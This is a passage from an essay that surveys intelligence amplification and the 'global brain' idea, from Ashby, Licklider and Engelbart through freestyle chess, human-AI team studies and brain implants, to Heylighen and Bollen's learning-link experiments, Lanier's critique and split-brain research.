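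Ashby had built a machine on this principle, the Homeostat, with four connected boxes and a stock of about 300,000 random settings. It kept changing its settings until four needles came to rest at the center. Nobody had worked out in advance which settings would do that. Ashby hoped to treat society the same way. People would specify, for example, fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family, and a machine would look for a social organization that stayed within those limits.

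Blind search is too slow for all but small problems. Trying every string of 73 binary digits at a million a second would take about 300 million years, though Ashby did discuss ways to narrow the search. Saying what you want is also harder than his example suggests, since a country could meet all three targets by deporting the poor. Once the machine is running, its designer has nothing left to do, so Ashby's amplifier is closer to the driverless taxi than to the navigation app.

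The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted a closer partnership between people and computers. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he compared it to the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it, neither of which can live without the other. In 1957 he had recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. Once, he spent hours converting the results of six experiments to a common measure, then saw the answer in a few seconds.

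If a computer did that 85% instantly, he would have worked about 6.7 times as fast, and a better computer could not have made him any faster. But Licklider also noticed that he chose problems partly by how much clerical work they needed, so the real gain might have been larger. One man's diary isn't much evidence, and he said he hoped he wasn't typical. He proposed that people set the goals, think of the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers do the routine work in between.

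He didn't expect the partnership to last. An Air Force study had estimated that machines would do serious thinking of their own by 1980, which left perhaps five years to develop it and fifteen to use it. "The 15 may be 10 or 500," he added, but he thought those years should be the most creative in history. He also warned of "humanly extended machines", in which people remain only to do what engineers have failed to automate.

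Two years later, the engineer Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* treated the person as one part of a system that also includes language, tools, methods and training. To see how much the tools matter, Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. His writing became slower and larger, and his arm got tired. If every pencil in history had been like that, he argued, people would have kept fewer records and worked out fewer long arguments on paper, and government and commerce would have developed differently.

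He also imagined a typewriter with a pen-like reader that could copy lines from an old draft into a new one. This would save typing, but the larger benefit is that a writer who can rearrange text easily can put thoughts down in any order and sort them out later. That makes more complicated ways of working practical, and these create a need for other tools.

Engelbart at first rejected Ashby's term because he wasn't trying to make people more intelligent. He later accepted it on the understanding that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system. On this view, a good accountant's ability is partly in the spreadsheet and partly in the training. This also makes amplification hard to test, because an experimenter can give someone a new tool for an afternoon, but the methods and training that make it valuable may take years to acquire.

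### What became of the 1993 projects

Vinge thought a PhD with a good workstation could probably get a perfect score on any written intelligence test. He listed seven projects that would take amplification further.

| Project | What came of it |
|---|---|
| People and programs searching together for the best solution to a hard problem | Players of the computer game Foldit found the structure of a viral protein in 2011. Since 2020 the AI program AlphaFold has predicted such structures without players |
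| Artists and computers creating together | Image generators, which make a finished picture from a sentence |
| Human-computer teams in chess tournaments | Matches from 1998, open tournaments from 2005 |
| Network access away from the desk | Smartphones |
| Decision support in which the user also guides the program | Chatbots that users correct as they go |
| Local networks that make teams more effective than their members | Shared documents and chat software in most offices |
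| The Internet as a combined human and machine tool | Wikipedia, open-source software and the text that trained today's AI models |

He got nearly everything on the list. But in protein folding and chess, where results are easy to score, the machine eventually did better without a human partner.

### Human-computer teams in chess

In 1985 the chess master Garry Kasparov played 32 computers at once and won every game. Twelve years later he lost to Deep Blue by 3½ to 2½ (Friedel, 2026, *Kasparov on machine intelligence*). Kasparov responded by trying to combine human and computer play. In 1998, in León, Spain, he and Veselin Topalov played a match in which each could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3 because the computers canceled out his advantage in calculation.

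The website Playchess held its first "freestyle" tournament, open to any mixture of people and machines, in 2005. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop, according to a passage by Kasparov in *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010). The surprise winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three computers, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Their ratings were 1685 and 1398, while a grandmaster's is usually around 2500. Against a 2500-rated player, the higher-rated of the two could expect to score about one point in 110 games.

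Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process could beat a strong human with a machine and a worse one. This became the standard example of successful amplification. The conditions for it were narrower than the slogan suggests. Suppose an engine finds the best move in a share a of positions. Its human partner corrects a share c of its mistakes but spoils a share f of its good moves. The team is better than the engine alone only if

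(1 − a)c > af.

If the engine is right 90% of the time and the human corrects half of its mistakes, the human can spoil up to about 5.6% of the good moves and still help. If the engine is right 99.9% of the time, the limit falls to about one good move in 2,000. The three computers probably helped the amateurs because disagreement between engines shows where a mistake is likely, so the humans knew when to step in.

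Engines kept improving, and the room for error shrank. In *AI in Chess/Kasparov*, the mathematician Chow (2010) wrote that the human contribution "keeps shrinking". He noted that the famous tournament took place two years before the engine Rybka raised the standard of computer play. Human-led teams kept winning for a while, and one, Intagrand, won a large freestyle event in 2014. In 2017 an engine called Zor, playing without human help, finished ahead of every human-led team in a similar event.

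One tournament doesn't establish when the human stopped adding strength to the team. Correspondence players still consult engines for days over a single move, but the best of them now draw nearly all their games with each other. The humans may add nothing, or play may already be too accurate to improve, since chess is probably a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Either way, the partnership worked well for roughly twelve years after 2005, close to Licklider's fifteen.

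### Experiments with human-AI teams

Chess is unusual because the machine became almost perfect. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives a broader picture, combining 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did much better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

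The result depended mostly on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the team beat them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did better, the team fell short of it by 0.54. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. At 55%, people do little better than chance, so they can't tell which of the AI's answers to reject.

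The type of task mattered too. Teams performed worse when making decisions and seemed to perform a little better when creating things such as text. That gain could have been chance, and only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creative work.

AI has improved greatly since mid-2023. If the pattern still holds, teams gain on fewer tasks and lose on more with each improvement. Many of the experiments also had people make the final decision in every case, which works badly when one partner is much stronger. A sensible team would let the AI handle most cases and send people the doubtful ones, but then each person would do less of the work.

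Newer studies have found that people with access to a capable AI may still fail to use it well. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. When given the full descriptions directly, the AI models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35% of cases, and did no better than people who used a search engine or any other method they liked. Users often left out important symptoms, and when the model suggested the right condition, they didn't always choose it.

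People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI allowed on a randomly chosen subset. The tasks with AI took 19% longer, but afterward the programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, its estimates suggested a speed-up, but it couldn't say how large because many programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Engelbart might have seen their reluctance as evidence that their methods had changed to fit the tool and that working without it had started to feel awkward.

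### Would a direct link to the brain help?

In the medical study, much of the information got lost between the user and the model, so a better connection between them might help. Vinge thought that a brain interface carrying even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise only pick from menus, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second.

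Existing implants mostly carry information out of the brain. In 2023 a team at Stanford decoded attempted speech from a paralyzed woman at 62 words a minute, and a team in San Francisco reached 78 with another patient. English text contains only about one bit of information per letter, because most letters are easy to guess from the ones before. At five letters a word, 78 words a minute is about 6.5 bits per second. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, reported in 2024 that its first user had controlled a cursor at about 8 bits per second. These rates are less than a tenth of the one Vinge called useful, but the implants have let patients hold a conversation or use a computer again.

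Progress in the other direction has been slower. In 2025 doctors reported that a retinal implant called PRIMA had let most of its users, who had lost their central vision, read letters again. The implant has 378 pixels. If each pixel switched on or off 30 times a second, it could carry at most about 11,000 bits per second, roughly 1% of Vinge's figure for the optic nerve.

More electrodes would raise these rates, but the brain may not be able to use the extra capacity. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behavior runs at about 10 bits per second. A very good typist, for example, makes ten keystrokes a second at about one bit each. The paper gives similar figures for solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, competing in memory contests and playing fast video games. The senses take in roughly a billion bits per second, but almost none of that information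 affects what a person does. The paper therefore predicts that a healthy person with a Neuralink implant would still communicate at about 10 bits per second, a rate that a telephone can already handle.

The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski replied in 2025 that this leaves out most of what the brain does. Keeping your balance on a rocky path, for example, takes constant fine corrections that you don't choose deliberately. This is a good objection to using 10 bits per second as a figure for the whole brain. It is a weaker reason to expect a brain interface to speed up thinking, because telling a computer what you want mostly involves deliberate choices. An implant might instead add a new sense or a new kind of memory. But Vinge thought that adding a new fast channel to the brain would be vastly harder than tapping into an existing one. He suggested starting with animal embryos, so that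 the brain could develop around the connection.

If the limit is anywhere near right, a person who gave instructions for eight hours straight would provide at most 288,000 bits, or 36 kilobytes, which is usually much less than a phone photo. People can get far more done with those 36 kilobytes than they do now, but only if the machine selects more of the result for them.

### When amplification becomes delegation

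Theoretical computer science moved far in this direction in 2026. In September 2025, Scott Aaronson described AI as being in a "sweet spot" where it probably couldn't write a whole research paper but could help an expert who was stuck (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Fourteen months later, Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026), in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, solved a problem that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. The new method finds it in time proportional to the size of the network, without random choices. The best earlier method of this kind exceeded that time by a factor that grows with the network, but so slowly that it stays below five for any network that could exist. The researchers wrote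 that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in a passage quoted by Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. They verified the proof, then simplified and clarified it.

Other papers from the same month, on closely related problems, show how gradual the change is:

- AI helped only with the writing of *Improved (Minimum) Spanning Tree Construction in the HYBRID Model* (2026).
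- It helped to draft several sections of *Space-Optimal Spanning Tree Algorithms in Bounded-Deletion Streams* (2026), refine an algorithm and check proofs.
- It helped to develop some of the proofs in *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026).
- The ideas behind the main theorems of *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) came out of discussions between the researchers and ChatGPT-6 Astra.

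These are the researchers' own descriptions, and "helped" can mean very different amounts of AI involvement. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that AI assistance in a major result is no longer surprising, so people may become less careful about describing it.

Ashby's measure doesn't help us decide where delegation starts. The researchers chose a famous problem, which took a few bits of selection, and the AI chose a proof from an enormous number of possible texts. By his measure, the AI is a very powerful amplifier, and it would be an even more powerful one if the researchers had done less.

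It is more useful to ask whether somebody else at the keyboard would have got the same result. A discussion with a specialist probably goes differently from one with a beginner, so the researchers who developed their theorems in conversation were probably amplified. With the spanning tree, a stranger who typed in the same well-known question might have received much the same ideas, so the discovery itself looks like delegation, although nobody has run the experiment. A stranger couldn't have checked or simplified the proof. But AI companies now publish many of their proofs in a form that a computer can check, so experts are needed less and less to check them.

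Simplifying proofs may remain human work for longer. In October OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow any method for solving a basic type of logic puzzle must be. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reported that researchers Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted their own proofs, aiming for simplicity rather than the strongest result. It recommended starting with O'Donnell's.

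Engelbart wanted his system to help people understand problems as well as solve them. The spanning tree result makes almost no practical difference to anyone's computer, so most of its value comes from people understanding it. By Engelbart's standard, the AI's proof amplified nobody until Khanna, Putterman and Song worked through it, and it now does the same for anyone who follows the simpler version they wrote.

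## The network as a brain: the global brain writers

Intelligence amplification starts with a person and adds better tools, but other writers started with the network. They expected people, computers and the links between them to form one thinking system for the planet, the global brain. Several of them expected this system to become the superhuman intelligence that others expected to arise in a data center. The term can mean anything from a good encyclopedia to a planet with experiences of its own, and evidence for the modest version gives little support to the bolder ones.

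### From an encyclopedia to a planetary mind

The novelist H. G. Wells made the most modest proposal. In the 1930s he called for a world encyclopedia, the World Brain, that a permanent institution organized like a university would keep up to date. People would still do all the thinking, but the encyclopedia would give them a shared memory and, Wells hoped, a shared picture of reality. Wikipedia now provides the shared memory, maintained by volunteers instead of an institution, but it hasn't led people to agree on a picture of reality.

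Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and paleontologist, believed that matter becomes more conscious as it becomes more complex. In his view, life had covered the Earth with a biosphere, and human thought was covering it with a noosphere, a layer of minds in ever closer contact. In 1945 he described this "planetisation" of humanity as irreversible, and he expected it to produce a new level of consciousness. His best evidence was the growth of nervous systems over the history of life, which is a trend in individual animals and doesn't show that a group of them becomes conscious.

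Valentin Turchin, a Soviet physicist and computer scientist, tried to explain how higher levels of organization appear. He proposed that they arise through metasystem transitions, in which several systems of one kind come together under a new system that controls them. In the simplest animals, one sensor works one muscle. Later animals combine many such reflexes, but evolution has fixed the connections. Then animals gain control over the connections and can learn. Thinking adds control over what they have learned, so a person can combine ideas that experience never joined. Turchin thought humanity might integrate in a similar way and become a "super-being". His stages describe the evolution of brains fairly well, but they leave open what would control an integrated humanity.

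The British writer Peter Russell gave the global brain its name in a 1982 book. He noted that a simple cell contains about ten billion atoms and the human cortex about ten billion nerve cells, and suggested that a new level of organization appears at around that number. By that reasoning, a planet with 8.3 billion people should be getting close. But two examples are too few to establish a rule, and better counts have since put the cortex at about 16 billion nerve cells. The connections also matter more than the number, since ten billion people who couldn't communicate would no more form a brain than ten billion unconnected neurons would.

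Vinge's 1998 list of routes included Gregory Stock's *Metaman* (1993), in which people and machines already form a superorganism, an organism made up of organisms, like an ant colony. The American mathematician Ben Goertzel gave people a smaller role. Heylighen writes in *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain* that Goertzel's 1996 "WorldWideBrain" would emerge from a community of intelligent programs spread across the Web.

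Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, broke the claim into four steps in 2008: people have built a superorganism out of all the computers online, and it becomes autonomous, then intelligent, and finally conscious. Separating the steps is useful because each needs its own evidence. A telephone network rerouting calls around a broken cable without anyone's help is weak evidence of autonomy and no evidence of consciousness.

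*Conceptions of a Global Brain* (Heylighen, 2011) reviews this history and sorts the writers into those who see society as a living system, those who want a universal store of knowledge, and those who expect a mind above the human level to evolve. Heylighen objected that almost none of them explained how the network would learn, solve problems or discover anything. He and his student Johan Bollen set out to supply the mechanism.

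### Links that strengthen with use

In the 1990s, each Web page's author chose its links but knew only a tiny fraction of the other pages. Heylighen and Bollen (1996), in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, proposed that the Web should find better links automatically. They borrowed a rule from neuroscience, usually credited to Donald Hebb, that connections between nerve cells strengthen when the cells are active at about the same time. A link between two pages would likewise grow stronger whenever somebody followed it.

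The details are in a companion paper. Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, gave every link a strength and used three rules to change it. Suppose a visitor goes from page A to page B and then to page C:

- Frequency adds 1 to the links the visitor used, A to B and B to C.
- Transitivity adds 0.5 to the shortcut from A to C.
- Symmetry adds 0.3 to the return links, B to A and C to B.

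Frequency rewards links that people already use. The other two rules suggest new ones, which then have to prove themselves.

The pair tested the rules twice in 1995, according to their project's website, Principia Cybernetica. Their small web had 150 pages, one for each of the most common English nouns. Each word had a link of tiny, random strength to every other word, but its page showed only the ten strongest links. Visitors clicked the word that seemed most closely related to the one at the top, and kept going until they got bored, usually after about ten clicks.

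The page for "mind" began with "table", "order", "figure", "party", "question", "school", "act", "history", "fact" and "wife". "Thought" was missing, so hardly anybody could choose it. Here is how the rules could bring it in:

1. A visitor to the page for "thought" happens to find "mind" there and clicks it. The link from "mind" back to "thought" gains 0.3. The untouched links from "mind" are all below 0.1, so "thought" goes straight to the top of the list.
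2. The next visitor to "mind" clicks "thought" and then "knowledge". The link from "mind" to "thought" rises to about 1.3, and the shortcut from "mind" to "knowledge" gains 0.5. "Knowledge" now appears second on the page for "mind", although nobody has ever chosen it there.
3. Later visitors settle the matter. Everyone who clicks "knowledge" from "mind" adds 1, and if nobody does, other words overtake it.

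The actual list changed quickly. After 600 clicks, an average of only four per word, none of the ten original words remained, and "thought", "idea" and "research" were at the top. After 4,200 clicks, the top five were "thought", "idea", "knowledge", "view" and "education".

### What the experiments found

The researchers estimated that about 1,200 people took part. The program had no information about what the words meant, but visitors' clicks sorted many of the words into sensible groups, such as one containing "century", "day", "evening", "week" and "year". The rules also strengthened some links before visitors began choosing them. Of the 20 strongest links in the second network, at least six received their first bonuses this way, from transitivity or symmetry.

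They also had a serious side effect. Words with many incoming links attracted more visitors, whose clicks made those links stronger. In the first experiment, nearly every path ended in a cluster of words about thinking, and words outside it stayed poorly connected because few people visited them. The symmetry rule, which Bollen and Heylighen added for the second experiment, reduced this problem by creating links that led back out of the cluster.

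Neither experiment measured the visitors' own associations, so nobody could check how well the network had captured them. Bollen and Heylighen therefore wrote a program that browsed like a person and had a known set of associations. In *A connectionist system to restructure hypertext networks into valid user models*, they report that the program trained 20 networks with 3,000 clicks each. On average, the finished networks had a correlation of 0.79 with one another and 0.82 with the program's associations (1 would be a perfect match). The two networks that people had trained had a correlation of only 0.58 with each other, though their rules also differed.

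This is decent evidence that the rules can recover a set of associations from behavior, but weaker evidence about crowds, whose associations can conflict in ways that a single simulated visitor's don't. The visitor's associations also came from the two earlier networks, which the same rules had built, although Bollen and Heylighen argued that any well-structured set would have worked. They didn't test whether people find things faster in such a network, which was its practical purpose.

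The Web of the time couldn't run the system. A browser sent each server the address of the page the visitor had just left, but transitivity also requires the page before that. Links were also part of a page's text, so a server couldn't easily rearrange them.

### From learning to thinking

Turchin's stages included thinking as well as learning. For thinking, Heylighen and Bollen relied on spreading activation, in which a search passes from each idea to the ideas connected with it. In their example, a dog owner is worried because the dog keeps licking the mirror. A search for "dog", "licking" and "mirror" would miss a page about animals that like to touch glass. Spreading activation could find it, because "dog" also activates "animal", "licking" activates "touching" and "mirror" activates "glass".

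Suppose each keyword starts with an activation of 1 and every link passes on half the activation. "Animal", "touching" and "glass" then get 0.5 each. A page with links from all three gets three times 0.25, or 0.75, while a page about dog food with a link only from "dog" gets 0.5. The best page therefore ranks first, even though it contains none of the owner's words.

They called the final stage metarationality, the ability to form new concepts and rules. If most mirror-licking dogs in the network's records also had a certain nervous disease, the network could infer that mirror-licking was a symptom, even if no vet had ever suggested it.

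Heylighen later put more weight on stigmergy, coordination through traces left in a shared medium. A biologist coined the word to describe how termites build. They drop mud more or less at random, but heaps attract more mud and grow into a mound that no termite planned. Wikipedia works partly this way. A reader fills a gap in an article, and the new paragraph prompts somebody else to correct a date. The learning links are another example, since each click leaves a trace that guides the next visitor.

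By 2012 Heylighen was working on a more general idea, challenge propagation. A challenge is any problem or opportunity that prompts someone to act. Whoever receives it deals with the part they can and passes on the rest. For example, a farmer posts a photo of spotted leaves, a neighbor recognizes a fungus, and a chemist who has never seen the farm suggests a treatment. Each person changes the challenge before passing it on, whereas in spreading activation the question stays the same as it travels. This describes people working together more realistically, but it would also fit a hospital, a supply chain or a post office.

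### Why Heylighen expected a network and not a separate AI

Chalmers described a series of machines that each design a smarter one. Heylighen (2012), in *A brain in a vat cannot break out*, replied that intelligence can't arise in a closed system, because it depends on constant, detailed interaction with the outside world. People and machines together have far more eyes, hands and practical knowledge than any single computer, so Heylighen concluded that superhuman intelligence could emerge only as a self-organizing network of humans, computers and other technologies. Last (2020), in *Global Brain*, calls this a "distributed singularity".

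The reply works well against a machine that improves itself with no contact with the world, but a separate AI can have that contact. Today's models learn from human writing, search the Web and run programs to see what happens. Heylighen shows that an intelligence needs an environment, and then treats the environment as part of the intelligence. That doesn't follow, since a botanist needs plants to study, and the plants aren't part of the botanist's intelligence.

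He could fairly answthat AI models get most of their knowledge from the writing of millions of people, so the network is already inside them. That is true of their training, but a trained model can run on a computer with no Internet connection and still solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. His argument is stronger for medicine or politics, where progress depends on new observations and other people's cooperation.

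Heylighen is also an optimist. In *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, Heylighen (2013) expected the network to tackle every challenge facing the global superorganism. He has since written that the system would probably acquire practical versions of omniscience, omnipresence, omnipotence and "omnibenevolence", though he acknowledged many dangers on the way. Omnibenevolence is the hardest of the four to believe, because self-organization produces not only termite mounds and encyclopedias but also traffic jams and bank runs, in which everybody responds sensibly to everybody else and the result suits nobody. In 1996 he and Bollen had been more cautious, conceding that society is much less integrated than the cells of an animal and that selfishness and competition put "fundamental obstacles" in the way.

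### A brain that nobody can test for

People can describe almost any connected system as a brain if they choose the comparisons freely. In *Updates About Superorganisms, Holospheres … and AEONs?*, Ronfeldt objects that Heylighen relies too much on comparisons with organisms and keeps looking for society's equivalents of organs, when he might learn more from studying forms of organization. An economist who wants to know why a market crashed, for instance, needs to know who owed money to whom, and gains little from hearing which organ the market resembles.

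Supporters disagree about when the global brain appears. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reported a talk in which the economist Glen Weyl said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as a collective, self-regulating system. Heylighen expected the global brain in the coming decades. Nobody has specified an observation that would decide between these views. The choice matters because, on Weyl's reading, the global brain is much the same as collective intelligence and can't be the event after which humans can no longer forecast.

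Heylighen and Bollen's best defense is that they turned the metaphor into a design that people can build and judge by its results. The word experiment shows that they did more than propose it. They also offered a criterion, though they may not have meant it as a test. A brain guides behavior toward goals, notices the effects and corrects its knowledge. They wrote that the Web of 1996 did none of this and that it "evolves, but does not adapt".

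Parts of today's Internet pass this test. An online store that recommends the wrong books sells fewer of them and adjusts. The planet as a whole has no common goal, so nobody can say which errors the network should learn from. Somebody who reaches for a cup and misses can correct the movement because they wanted the cup. But a rumor that spreads around the world in a day is a failure to people who wanted the truth and a success to those who wanted attention.

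### Lanier against the hive mind

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier thought talk of a collective mind was harmful as well as vague. His *Digital Maoism* (2006) begins with his own Wikipedia entry, which called him a film director because he had once made a short experimental film. Whenever somebody corrected this, the old version returned within a day.

Lanier cared less about such mistakes than about what happens to authorship. He described a website called popurls, which collected links from other link-collecting sites. In late May 2006 it gave a student's ice-cream-eating record at least as much prominence as a serious earthquake in Java, and it didn't mention a possible advance in treating diabetes. Lanier argued that each layer hides the people who wrote the material, until the result seems to come from the Web itself. Readers then lower their standards to make the collective look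 intelligent. He wrote that treating the Internet as an entity with something to say means "devaluing those people and making ourselves into idiots".

He did accept that crowds can be clever. The average of a class's guesses at the number of jelly beans in a jar is usually very close, but some individual has to fill the jar and ask the question. In a passage that LWN's *Digital Maoism* quoted, he argued that collectives do well where people can agree on how to measure the result, and badly where taste and judgment matter.

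The essay drew about a dozen replies. The writer Clay Shirky called the hive mind a catchphrase of people who don't understand Wikipedia, according to the Institute for the Future of the Book's *shirky (and others) respond to lanier's "digital maoism"*. He saw Wikipedia as an engaged community with a growing set of rules. Others objected that Lanier had lumped together very different systems and that small groups write many Wikipedia articles, according to Edge's *The 6th Annual Year in Ideas*. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff (2006) was friendlier. In *Response to Jaron Lanier's Digital Maoism*, he read the essay as a call for individuals to keep a check on collective activity, and warned that a badly developed group mind might decide that any one of us was a threat.

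Shirky was right about Wikipedia, but this supports the idea of a global brain less than it might seem. If Wikipedia works because editors argue, follow rules and ban vandals, it looks more like a well-run institution than a brain, and closer to what Wells had in mind.

Bollen and Heylighen had answered part of Lanier's criticism ten years before he made it. Learned links wouldn't replace the ones an author had chosen, and popularity would count only among links from the same page. Visitors to a page on a rare disease would mostly be people who knew or cared about it, so their clicks would lead to other specialized pages. This answer is good for obscure subjects but less convincing for pages that everyone visits. In Bollen and Heylighen's own first experiment, nearly all the traffic ended up in one place.

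### Many worldviews on one network

Viktoras Veitas and David Weinbaum, who worked with Heylighen's group in Brussels, agreed that intelligence is spreading through a network of people and machines, but they didn't think it should come together in one mind. *A World of Views* (2014) describes a future with many interacting intelligences, each with its own worldview, meaning the whole set of beliefs, values and habits through which a person, a community or a machine makes sense of things. Their follow-up, *Cognitive Development of the Web* (2015), equates growth in an agent's intelligence with the evolution of its worldview.

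Their argument starts from the fragility of a closely connected, rapidly changing world, where a local accident can spread everywhere and past experience becomes a worse guide. A central planner must therefore work with models that keep failing, and when the top of a hierarchy fails, the whole organization may stop. Evolution copes with surprises without predicting them, because it tries many variations, loses little when one fails, and spreads the ones that succeed. Veitas and Weinbaum compare this to a ship lost at sea that launches small boats in every direction. Some won't come back, but the chance that at least one finds land is much better than if the whole ship had followed its best guess.

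For society to work like this, worldviews have to be diverse, open to one another, and modular, so that a community can borrow one idea from its neighbors without adopting all their beliefs. Temporary coalitions would replace nation states, and people could belong to several at once. Their model was open-source software. Eight programmers started the Apache web server in 1995, and by 2013 it ran about half of the world's websites. People might even choose to merge their minds into groups with many bodies. Like Vinge, they expected a Cambrian explosion of new kinds of intelligence.

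The comparison with evolution assumes that each failure stays small, but Veitas and Weinbaum themselves say that one person of modest means could build a nuclear device or a lethal germ. The damage from such an experiment wouldn't stay local. Life on Earth has survived several mass extinctions, but most species didn't, and humanity is only one species. Their proposal also needs a common platform that everyone can use and that maintains the conditions of abundance. Whoever runs it would have enormous power over all the worldviews that depend on it. They acknowledge some of the other difficulties, including that the future they propose requires a fundamental change in human psychology and that no individual would be guaranteed a safe life.

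### The predictions and today's Internet

Heylighen and Bollen made their forecasts when most people had never used the Web, and several have held up well.

| Forecast of 1996 | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Virtually all human knowledge goes online | Much of it has, though a lot remains in private files or behind paywalls |
| Links between pages adapt to use | Authors still choose most links on their pages, but search engines and recommendation systems learn from clicks |
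| Software agents answer vague questions | AI models do this routinely |
| The network forms new concepts and rules | AI models make discoveries in some fields |
| People are almost always connected | Smartphones have made this normal in most countries |

They wanted to change the Web's public protocols so that any server could strengthen its links. Instead, the learning happened inside companies, which collected the clicks and kept what they learned to themselves. A Google executive testified in 2023, for example, that the company's search ranking uses records of what people click. The companies also decide which behavior to reward, often whatever keeps people watching.

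Language models have come closest to the thinking Web. In training, a model predicts human text, compares its prediction with the real text and adjusts its internal connections, so it has the error correction that the Web lacked. It can help with the mirror-licking dog if the owner mentions the important symptoms. But its connections are inside one system that one company trained, whereas Heylighen expected the thinking to happen across the Web. So far he has been mostly wrong about that, though he was largely right about what the technology would do.

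Lanier objected to websites that removed "the scent of people" until the Web resembled an oracle. His criticism also fits chatbots better than it fitted Wikipedia. A chatbot's answer may draw on thousands of writers without naming any of them, while Wikipedia keeps a public record of every edit.

The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) thinks a global brain is now forming around these AI services, with many people becoming nodes in it. She argues that separate AI products from different companies could organize themselves into a larger, opaque system. Engineers might make each product safe and still have no control over the larger system. She and Heylighen expect a similar process but disagree about whether to welcome it.

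Veitas and Weinbaum hoped that peer-to-peer technology would dissolve the largest centers of power. They knew this went against the recent history of the Internet, which had begun as a network of roughly equal computers and had come to depend on a few giants such as Google, Facebook and Amazon. Some of the trends they listed have since moved toward centralization too. Bitcoin has no central bank, but many of its owners keep their coins with a few large exchanges, and a handful of platforms dominate online courses. The cost of training the most capable AI models has created more centers of power. Models that anyone can download and modify work against this, because a community can adapt one to its own worldview without asking the company that trained it.

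## Joining minds: bandwidth, delay, copying and merging

The Internet already links billions of people and machines, but nobody has shown that it has merged any two of them into one mind. Perhaps the links carry too little information, which would fit Vinge's idea in *Technological Singularity* that bandwidth, the amount of information a connection carries per second, might set the boundary between one self and another. He thought our ideas of good and evil assume separate, unchanging minds with only low-bandwidth links between them. He called all this a glimmering and gave no threshold, but we can try the idea on some numbers.

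### From speech to data centers

Speech carries about 40 bits per second. The corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibers between the two halves of the brain, has around 200 million fibers. If each fiber carries 1 to 10 bits per second, the total is 200 million to 2 billion bits per second, at least five million times the rate of speech. Most people feel that they have one mind and that the person across the table has another. If two connected parts count as one mind above some threshold of bandwidth, a threshold anywhere between these two rates would give the right answer in both cases.

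Joining two minds takes more than bandwidth. One network cable between AI servers commonly carries 400 billion bits per second, hundreds of times more than the corpus callosum, but two servers that use it to back up a film archive don't become one mind. People at a play take in roughly a billion bits per second through their senses without becoming one mind with the actors. For two minds to join, the information has to change what the receiver believes, remembers and does, and it probably has to flow both ways.

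A better version of Vinge's rule might compare the traffic between two parts with the traffic inside each. Two people in conversation exchange 40 bits per second, while each brain handles far more internally. But the brain doesn't fit this version very well. Only about one in eighty nerve cells in the cortex sends a fiber to the other half, so most of the traffic stays within a half. If the two halves do form one mind, a link that carries fairly little traffic must be enough to join them. Surgeons have cut that link, so its role can be tested.

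### Split brains

Since the 1940s, surgeons have occasionally cut the corpus callosum to treat severe epilepsy. Each half of the brain sees the opposite side of the visual field and mostly controls the opposite hand, and the left half usually controls speech. An experimenter can therefore show something to one half and question the other.

Early split-brain results suggested two minds in one head. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient called Joe who saw the word "Texas" on his left side. His left hand drew a cowboy hat, and he couldn't explain why. In another experiment, Joe saw a digit on his left and had to name it. He guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down to signal a higher or lower number until he got it right. A digit contains about 3.3 bits, and each gesture supplied at most one bit. If Joe did have two minds, they were communicating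 far more slowly than two people talking. But he may have known the digit all along and had trouble saying it.

Other results look more like one mind. Most patients behave normally after the operation and report feeling unchanged. When a light flashes anywhere in view, they can say where it was or point to it with either hand. They can also judge whether two sloping lines, one on each side, would meet if extended. But most can't tell whether two shapes on opposite sides are the same. De Haan and his co-authors conclude that perception is largely split but control of the body remains largely unified.

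The remaining unity has several possible explanations. The operation leaves connections deeper in the brain intact, and each half has some control over both arms. The halves may also have learned to cue each other with tiny movements of the eyes or face. If cueing explains the unity, a patient could behave like one person and still have two minds.

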